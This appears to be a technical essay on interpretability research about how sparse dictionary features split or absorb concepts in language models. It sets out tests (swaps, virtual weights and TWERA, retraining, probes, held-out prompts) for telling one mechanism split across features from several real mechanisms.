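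Many of the other changes are probably real but uninteresting. A "banana" feature fires because the prompt now contains the word "banana", but that doesn't mean the model answers the question in a new way. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that something important changed. Gemma-2-2B answered 24.4% of the questions correctly without an added word, 19.9% with a polite word and 15.6% with a strongly toxic one. A dictionary used only for analysis can't cause that drop. But the same mechanism could have worked less well. Also, when the models could answer freely instead of with a single token, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

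### The reply from those who favour grouping

Someone who favours grouping can accept that GPT-2 uses a different method for each name order and still doubt that this explains the variation in feature graphs. ACC++ explains why attention heads attend where they do, whereas attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. ACC++ also treats each MLP layer as a single component, so it doesn't break down the part of the model that contains most of the nodes that differ between two feature graphs.

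The two sources of variation can also occur together. On indirect object identification, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small spread one two-valued variable over at least ten features, and two methods can't account for all of them.

Studies that don't use a dictionary also find sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for heads whose output corresponds to words related to the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 25 in layer 16 promotes words about cities on questions about capitals, whether the prompt contains an instruction or a list of examples, but it promotes words about companies on questions about which company makes a product.

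Grouping features may even be necessary to find real differences. Suppose two families of prompts share eight of ten steps. With one feature per step, graphs overlap completely within a family and by 0.67 across families. If each step has five interchangeable variants, as in the earlier calculation, those overlaps fall to about 0.11 and 0.09, and the families become hard to tell apart.

### What merging would hide

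If researchers merge different features or circuits, the result may not describe any prompt correctly. A merged circuit for GPT-2 would contain both the "second item" signals and the more general structural ones. You might expect removing the "second item" signals to hurt performance on every prompt, when it should mainly affect BABA prompts. Averaging the inputs to the copying head would be worse, because the two sets of signals partly cancel.

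Using one circuit for both prompt orders can also hide that a circuit found on one order works well on the other, but not the reverse. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on BABA prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.94 on those prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.87 on ABBA prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. However, the ABBA circuit scored 0.86 on BABA prompts when the researchers used a second attribution method, so the extraction method may account for much of the asymmetry.

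For factual questions, merging could hide the difference between reasoning and recall. A single merged circuit for state capitals would suggest that replacing "Texas" with "California" always changes the answer to "Sacramento", but the model could still answer "Austin" on prompts where the direct path from Dallas dominates.

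## How to tell one split mechanism from several real ones

It is safe to merge two features if the model would work the same way with either one in the other's place. The features' descriptions are often not enough to determine this. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic, describe two features that look alike but have different effects.

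The question "What is the color of grass?" activates several cross-layer transcoder features for the word "green". Two of them, Features A and B, fire on the same word of the prompt, come from similar middle layers and promote words for green. The text that activates them most strongly is also similar, mostly code that mentions the colour. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A didn't change it.

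Feature A mainly connects to later features for hex codes, strings such as #6dbe5b that specify colours in code. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The team therefore expected Feature A to matter when they asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A complete comparison would also inhibit Feature B on that question.

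A method that groups features by description would probably put both in one "green" family. Ablating the whole family should change both answers, so the family would seem to be a shared step, even though each answer depended on a different member.

The team saw the same thing with "What is the color of a sapphire?", which activates three features that seem related to blue. The first turned out to be about naming the colour blue, the second about the red-green-blue triple that screens use, and the third about colours in general. Of the three, only the first changed the answer when inhibited.

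To test whether connections help tell such features apart, the team collected 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. If the correct feature is ranked $r$ out of $n$, the score is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

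| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| That text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the activating text alone, Opus did little better than chance. Connections helped more than promoted tokens, but a score of 0.355 in a group of five still puts the correct feature between second and third place. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The team also chose groups with exactly one effective feature, so the test doesn't show how often look-alikes differ. Look-alikes are easy to find, though. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports five coffee features in one dictionary and concludes that descriptions are a poor way to tell them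 apart.

### Virtual weights and TWERA

The edges of an attribution graph change with the prompt. To compare what two features connect to in general, researchers start from virtual weights, which don't. The virtual weight from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is

$$V_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{enc,t}\Big\rangle,$$

the dot product of the target's encoder with everything the source writes before the target's layer. It is large if the source writes in a direction to which the target responds. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the part of the edge that runs straight through the residual stream. The rest of the edge runs through attention heads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a similar separation for single-layer transcoders, with an activation that depends on the prompt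 and a weight that doesn't.

Virtual weights are hard to interpret on their own because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Most pairs therefore have some virtual weight between them, even if they never interact. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their small research model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of the weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected features that never fired together.

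Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer model. Along the direct path from input to output, the token "IN" has its largest virtual weight to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Some of the other large weights were useful, so a weight's size doesn't show whether it is useful. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01.

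To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which Goel and colleagues used for their ranking test:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s\to t}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation over a large body of text, weighting each token by how strongly the target fires on it. If the two features never fire together, TWERA is zero. For a "say a game name" feature in the research model, the connections with the highest TWERA made much more sense than those with the largest virtual weights.

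TWERA also has weaknesses. It handles suppression badly, because a feature that suppresses another rarely fires at the same time as it. It leaves out connections through attention. Some tiny virtual weights get high TWERA values, so the firing statistics can affect the value more than the connection itself does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on the text researchers use to collect those statistics.

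### How splitting changes a feature's connections

Feature splitting affects TWERA but not virtual weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general feature has activation 3 whenever a certain target fires, and that the virtual weight between them is 0.4. TWERA is then $3\times0.4=1.2$. If the general feature splits into five variants that write the same direction, each active at 3 in a fifth of the contexts, every variant still has a virtual weight of 0.4. But each variant's average activation over the target's tokens is only $3/5=0.6$, so its TWERA is 0.24, a fifth of the original.

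The five values again add up to 1.2, even if the contexts aren't equally common, because the variants' activations add up to the original's on every token. A researcher who has identified the family can therefore recover the original connection by adding the variants' TWERA values. But researchers might overlook the family in the first place, because an unrelated feature with a TWERA of 0.3 would outrank all five variants in a list of the target's inputs.

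The effect is different if the dictionary splits the target as well, along the same contexts. Assume that the source's direction overlaps equally with the encoders of all five target variants:

| Connection | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| General source to general target | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| One source variant to general target | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Source variant to target variant, same context | 0.4 | 1.2 |
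| Source variant to target variant, different contexts | 0.4 | 0 |

TWERA makes this single connection look like five strong, separate ones. If a dictionary split every step by kind of text, a map of TWERA values would show a separate circuit for each kind. Two features can therefore have completely different lists of downstream features and still be interchangeable.

If two variants have nearly the same virtual weights to the features that matter for a task but very different TWERA values, they probably do the same thing in different contexts. If their virtual weights also differ, as one would expect for the two "green" features, they probably have different roles. Goel and colleagues compared downstream features to predict which feature would change an answer, but nobody appears to have used virtual weights and TWERA together to detect splits.

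The test works less well for absorption. If the feature for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, it has a virtual weight to a later feature that promotes the letter S. But that later feature fires on many other words, and TWERA divides by its total activation, so the connection from a rare word's feature looks weak. Features that fire almost only near "short" would rank higher.

### Addition, where researchers can check every case

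For most features, researchers have to guess from examples what the feature responds to. For addition they can test every case, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them as prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. These operand plots fully describe how a feature responds to the task. A feature for one of the two numbers makes a horizontal or vertical stripe, a feature for their sum makes a diagonal, and a feature for last digits makes a regular grid of points.

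In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths:

| | Reads from the numbers | Combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "6 + 9" | Sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "near 36 + near 60" | Sum is near 92 |

Together, "ends in 5" and "near 92" give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which kept the rough size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. This pattern isn't perfectly reliable, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

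The team also mapped the virtual weights between 2,931 features that are prominent when the small research model does addition. Because the map contains only features that are active on addition problems, much of the interference disappears, and most of the connections make sense without TWERA. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

These combining features, which the researchers call lookup-table features, look like a split. Five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. If each pair has its own feature, each feature fires on 200 of the 1,000 problems whose answer ends in 5, and no two fire together. A researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that the dictionary had split one "ends in 5" feature into five.

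But the model needs this step. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a sum of one part from the first number and one from the second. Write it as $f(a,b)=p(a)+q(b)+c$. Then

$$f(6,9)+f(7,8)=f(6,8)+f(7,9).$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, those two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The pairs 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so the feature must also fire on at least one of them, though neither sum ends in 5. A single feature therefore can't detect every sum ending in 5 directly from the two numbers. The model needs separate features for particular pairs first and can combine them afterwards. Merging the five features would hide how the model gets from two digits to their sum.

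Merging features by description could also combine two successive steps. The researchers first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for an "ends in 5" feature because a 5 often followed the text that activated it. They used the operand plots to tell the two apart. They also had trouble distinguishing features for sums of roughly the same size but different precision, and they expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case. The automatic labels that Patel and colleagues generated for features in Gemma-2-2B rarely identified arithmetic mechanisms.

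Even complete operand plots don't show how many mechanisms there are. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers as positions on circles and uses them for addition, including working out that six months after August is February. If Claude does something similar, many lookup-table features might be pieces of one geometric operation, much as the character-count features are pieces of one curve. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The argument about 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 shows that one feature isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the model treats each pair as a separate rule.

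### Putting one variant in another's place

The most direct test of whether two variants are interchangeable is to swap them. The first step is to zero the variant that fires on a prompt and check that the answer gets worse. The second is to add the other variant at the same position and strength. If the answer recovers, the later layers can use either one. A random feature that writes an equally large vector serves as a control.

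The swap can't fail if the two decoders are identical, because a feature affects the model only through its decoder's output. The swap is informative when the decoders are similar but not identical, because it shows whether later layers respond to the difference.

The swap tests only a feature's effect on later layers. On 36 + 59, replacing the "6 + 9" feature with the "7 + 8" feature should leave the last digit unchanged, although the two respond to different digits. So a researcher also needs to compare what activates the variants. If the main difference is that one variant also receives input from features for legal text, that difference may be incidental. If the variants respond to different parts of the calculation, as with pairs of digits, merging them would hide a step. For attention heads, ACC++ allows a similar comparison of inputs without a dictionary.

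Lindsey and colleagues ran several swaps with features that should change the answer. In one, Claude had to work out the year in a journal citation from the volume number, 36. Replacing "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features changed the year from 1995 to 1998. In another, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The team replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This swap only worked at about four times the features' normal activation, so it is weaker evidence than a swap at normal strength.

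None of these swaps replaced a feature with a suspected duplicate to see whether the answer stayed the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues came closest when they exchanged whole circuits between common and rare words.

Both variants need to be compared on the same prompt, because a single feature's effect can change with the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how next-token scores changed. They studied three kinds of sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, and found that few features had a consistent effect. Features involved in copying or following rules varied most, as expected if the word to copy changes with the prompt. A "say a capital" feature might similarly raise the score of "Austin" on a prompt about Texas and "Sacramento" on one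 about California. If one variant is tested on the Texas prompt and the other on the California prompt, they can look different even if they are the same.

A similarity score that averages over prompts can't solve this. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines the causal similarity of two features by comparing the changes in output that each one causes on the same inputs. If the later computation is linear, this equals

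$$\rho_{act}\times\cos(Jd_1,Jd_2),$$

where $\rho_{act}$ measures how much the features fire together, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder vectors, and $J$ turns those vectors into changes in the output. Variants that never fire together have $\rho_{act}=0$, so their causal similarity is zero even if they write the same vector. To compare them, a researcher has to insert one where it wouldn't normally fire.

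Removing one variant may have little effect if other features carry the same information or the model recovers it from another token (*Many Are My Names*, 2026). In the paper's preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. A better test is therefore to zero every suspected variant at every relevant position and then restore them one at a time.

The model's answer is also a better guide to whether a swap worked than the list of features that fire afterwards. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active. In five public pairs of dictionaries for neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A small change was enough to switch the features nearest the cutoff on or off. Two swaps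 could therefore produce the same answer with somewhat different lists of active features.

A researcher should first check whether the variant missing from a graph is inactive, because pruning may have removed it. In Lindsey and colleagues' three graphs for the opposite of "small", 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

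### Retraining the dictionary

Researchers can train a new dictionary with a different random seed or number of features. If the border between two variants is an accident of training, it may fall somewhere else in the new dictionary.

Many features don't reappear when a dictionary is retrained with a different seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of dictionaries of the same size and matched their features one to one by direction. It found matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096, and 54.5% in those with 32,768. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of features in same-sized GPT-2 dictionaries, but they counted any feature with a sufficiently similar neighbour, so several features could share the same counterpart.

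One-to-one matching is unsuitable for finding splits. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives a formal model of splitting in which the activation similarity between a general feature and one of its variants is the square root of the variant's share of the general feature's squared activity. With five equal variants, each similarity is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 would reject all five, although together they reproduce the general feature exactly.

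The paper instead divides each feature's activity among several counterparts. In one example, features from two runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's activity matched the second's, but that overlap made up only 55% of the second's activity. A one-to-one match would have hidden that the second feature covered more.

Matching to several features also works better for attribution graphs. Li transferred graphs between dictionaries trained from different seeds. Describing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other dictionary scored 0.57, versus 0.22 for one-to-one matching. Counting only each dictionary's active features still lost much of the graph, and the lost part lay on features just below the activation cutoff. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the better match between groups. It predicts that dictionaries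 trained from different seeds will agree more on the space a group of features covers than on the individual directions within it.

Some disagreement would occur even without retraining. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and drew a new sample of prompts. The connections in the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the combined direction of the features was more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. A retraining test needs a similar baseline from resampling prompts, and it should compare the combined effect of a feature family as well as its individual members.

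If the border between two variants moves when the seed changes, it probably doesn't reflect separate mechanisms. If it stays, the result is less clear, because the training objective favors splitting in every run. A dictionary with spare features will tend to separate capital from lowercase L whatever its starting weights, even if the model uses both in the same way. Changing the dictionary size can mislead in the opposite direction, because a small dictionary may combine two real mechanisms into one feature. The "during" experiment compared several dictionary sizes but didn't test whether the narrower features recurred with a new seed.

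### Probing where the general feature is silent

Absorption needs a different test because the general feature doesn't fire and there may be no variant to swap in. A probe like the one Chanin and colleagues used for first letters can show whether the concept is still present.

The probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. A researcher also has to remove the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe in layer 20 of a language model:

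| What the researchers removed | Statements on which behaviour changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that matched the direction and had a strong estimated effect | 12.1% |
| 16 features that matched the direction best | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

The share of the effect recovered rose from about a third to two thirds when features were chosen by their estimated effect as well as by how well they matched the direction. Checking effects as well as decoders can therefore help find the feature that has absorbed a concept.

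Probes are most useful for intermediate steps, such as the first letter of a word or the state that contains a city. A probe for "the next word is 'during'" would succeed on any prompt where the model is about to output "during", whichever mechanism produced that output.

### Trying the group on new prompts

A family of features should also work on prompts that the researcher didn't use to find it. Larger groups have an advantage here, so the test needs random groups for comparison. Suppose five unrelated features each fire on 20% of prompts, independently of one another. At least one of them fires on

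$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

of prompts. A researcher who counted the group as present on all of these might think it had found a mechanism that generalises to two thirds of cases. Five variants from a clean split would cover every prompt that uses the step, with exactly one active each time. In the random group, exactly one feature is active on only 41% of prompts.

The random groups should match the family in number of features, layer, firing rate and output magnitude. The family passes if ablating it harms the answer much more than ablating the random groups does. Birardi and Paulo included random controls in their entity swaps, but their method forms new groups for every graph. A stricter test would form the groups on one set of prompts and use them unchanged on another that includes different kinds of text.

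### An invented case

In this invented example, a researcher has 200 prompts about state capitals, half of them encyclopedia sentences and half quiz questions. Feature 310 fires on 95 of the sentences and none of the questions, while feature 742 fires on 91 of the questions and none of the sentences. Both promote the names of capitals, and neither fires on the remaining 14 prompts.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
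|---|---|---|
| Swap | On quiz questions, zeroing 742 lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.30. Adding 310 raises it to 0.75, and adding a random feature raises it to 0.31. | Later layers can use either feature. |
| Connections | Virtual weights to features for particular capitals are nearly the same, but TWERA values differ. | The features have the same effect in different contexts. |
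| Retraining | A smaller dictionary has one feature for both kinds of prompt. A new seed gives two features again, but one fires on short prompts and the other on long ones. | The border between sentences and questions is an accident of training. |
| Probe | On the 14 silent prompts, a probe detects a request for a capital in 12. Removing its direction harms the answer on 11 of these. | Other features have probably absorbed the step on 11 prompts. |
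| New prompts | On 100 new prompts, including news and chat, 310 or 742 fires on 58. Zeroing them there lowers the probability by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for matched random groups. | The group matters on new prompts but is incomplete. |

The swap restores 90% of what the ablation removed, so merging the two features makes sense, as long as the word "capital" activates both and they differ only in how they respond to the style of the text. If adding feature 310 had left the probability near 0.31, the researcher should have kept them separate, even though a smaller dictionary has one feature for both.

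If we count the 11 prompts with absorption, the shared step now appears on 197 of the original 200. On the other three, the model may have gone straight from the city to the state capital. To check, the researcher could suppress the state features on those prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably took the shortcut, and the three prompts belong in a separate circuit.
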